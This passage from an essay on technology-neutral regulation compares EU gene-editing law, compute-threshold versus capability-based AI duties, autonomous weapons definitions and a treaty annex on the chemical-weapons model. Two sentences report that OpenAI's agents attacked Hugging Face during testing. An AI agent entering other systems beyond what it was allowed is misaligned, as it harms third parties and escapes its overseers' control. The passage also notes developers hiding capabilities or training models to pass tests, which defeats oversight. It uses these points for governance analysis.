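The general ban has therefore lasted without amendment, while the schedules have needed updating and were still incomplete afterwards. But the schedules give inspectors something definite to check, which a ban based on intention can't do by itself.

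### Gene editing and a law about technique

Europe's rules on genetically modified organisms depend on the technique used to make them. A 2001 directive required safety assessment and approval for organisms whose genes people had altered in ways that don't occur naturally. It exempted mutagenesis, a technique breeders had used for decades, in which they expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants.

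CRISPR, a gene-editing tool described in 2012, can make a single chosen change to a plant's DNA, whereas radiation can make thousands of random ones. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption from GMO rules covered only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants needed approval as GMOs. A plant with one small edit then faced far stricter rules than a plant with thousands of unknown mutations, even if both had the same useful trait.

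The court's decision was reasonable, because the directive's preamble mentioned a long safety record and CRISPR had none. But legislators had used a plant's method of production as a proxy for its risk, and that proxy failed when a new method appeared.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, use the GMO rules as a warning about evasion. They write that seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to avoid the rules, although the resulting crops may be at least as risky as GMOs. Since these methods are much older than the directive, evasion can explain only part of their use.

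On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a reform of its rules for gene-edited plants. Edited plants equivalent to conventional ones get a simplified procedure, while the rest stay under adapted GMO rules, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how breeders made them. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't use the simplified procedure.

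The rules apply two years after they enter into force, so breeders must wait until 2028, ten years after the ruling. Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route to approval. The new law limits the number and type of changes that a plant in the easier category may have, and those limits could become outdated too.

### One AI duty written two ways

Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the case for a framework convention on AI, doubts that governments should ban AI techniques. According to Chesterman's review of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas's reasons are that many techniques have both civilian and military uses, and that others don't correspond neatly to a particular harm. Maas would focus on capabilities. Here is the same duty in both forms:

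| | By training computation | By capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, have an independent body test it | Before releasing a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, have an independent body test it |
| Durability | Poor, because training methods improve | Better, because the danger stays the same |
| Verification | Fairly easy, from records of chips and electricity | Hard, because inspectors need the model and a good test |
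| Evasion | Use less computation in training and more afterwards | Avoid looking for the ability, or hide it |
| Room for dispute | Small, mostly about how to count | Large, especially over "substantially" and "novice" |

The capability version is also circular, since a developer may need to test a model to find out whether the rule requires testing. A drafter could fix this by applying the duty whenever a developer has reason to suspect that the model has the capability, but careless developers would be less likely to notice such reasons. A compute threshold avoids this problem.

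Wang and colleagues explain why tests of general-purpose models are hard to write into law. A program that predicts whether borrowers will repay has one task, a known range of uses and results that another tester can reproduce. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training people give it. Ansari adds that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. Drafters should therefore specify whether a capability rule covers the model alone or the model with the tools users are likely to add.

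Even a careful experiment may not settle a dispute. Suppose 40 novices with a model's help and 40 without it attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory task. Six succeed with the model and two without it. A regulator could say that the model tripled the success rate. The company could answer that if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Both would be right, so the treaty would have to specify which side prevails when the evidence is this uncertain.

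Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and consequences, and would rely on technical measures such as computation only if a neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. A first screen for AI that could help with biological weapons probably meets these conditions, because a regulator can't wait for the consequences. A technical rule for software that ranks job applicants doesn't, since existing discrimination law deals with the result.

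Wording based on capabilities can also become outdated, as the proposed ban on systems capable of longer-range planning already has. Both versions in the table contain an assumption of the kind Birnhack looked for, because they apply "before releasing" a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so neither version would have required an independent test before that attack. Drafters could look for such assumptions by asking what would happen if each noun or verb no longer described how companies work.

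### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Governments have argued about similar wording in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The American military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a new technique won't make it obsolete. But it covers guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and arguably landmines.

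In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons. Among other features, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what humans expected. A ban with that definition might last indefinitely because few armies would want such a weapon, but most of the weapons that worry other countries would remain legal.

Recent drafts in the talks are closer to the American wording. They describe a system that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Many governments would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest, so the definition wouldn't have to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Verification would remain difficult, because a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval without changing its appearance.

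On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### A general duty with specific tests in an annex

An AI treaty could copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI treaty's main text might require governments to prevent developers from giving people substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. An annex would list the compute thresholds, capabilities and tests that trigger declarations and inspections, and the parties could update it by one of the faster amendment procedures.

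The treaty should state that the annex is incomplete, as the chemical treaty does for its schedules. Otherwise a developer could defend a dangerous model by saying it had passed every listed test. The annex also needs criteria for new entries. Under the guidelines in OPCW (2019), governments consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's purpose. These criteria connect the list to the general ban, so governments debating a new entry must argue at least partly about danger.

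Secrecy could leave gaps in an AI annex, as it once kept Novichoks off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might teach people what to ask, and developers could train their models to pass it. The annex could name the ability and the required standard of testing, while a technical body kept the questions confidential.

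The analogy is weakest on intention. Someone who makes a nerve agent as a weapon has a forbidden purpose, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. A ban based on purpose would cover deliberate misuse but not accidents like this. To cover accidents, the main text would need a duty based on effects, such as a duty to prevent AI systems from entering other people's computers without permission, with containment standards in the annex.

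General wording also leaves someone else to decide which technical details matter. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, treats this delegation as the common feature of all technology-neutral rules, and asks who receives the power and what safeguards apply. Bennett Moses similarly argued in 2007 that neutral drafting alone can't cope with changing technology, and that a legal system needs institutions that keep adjusting the law. An AI treaty would have to empower a body to decide that an unlisted model breaches the general duty, and to order an inspection before the parties have updated the annex. Without that power, governments would probably enforce only what the annex listed.
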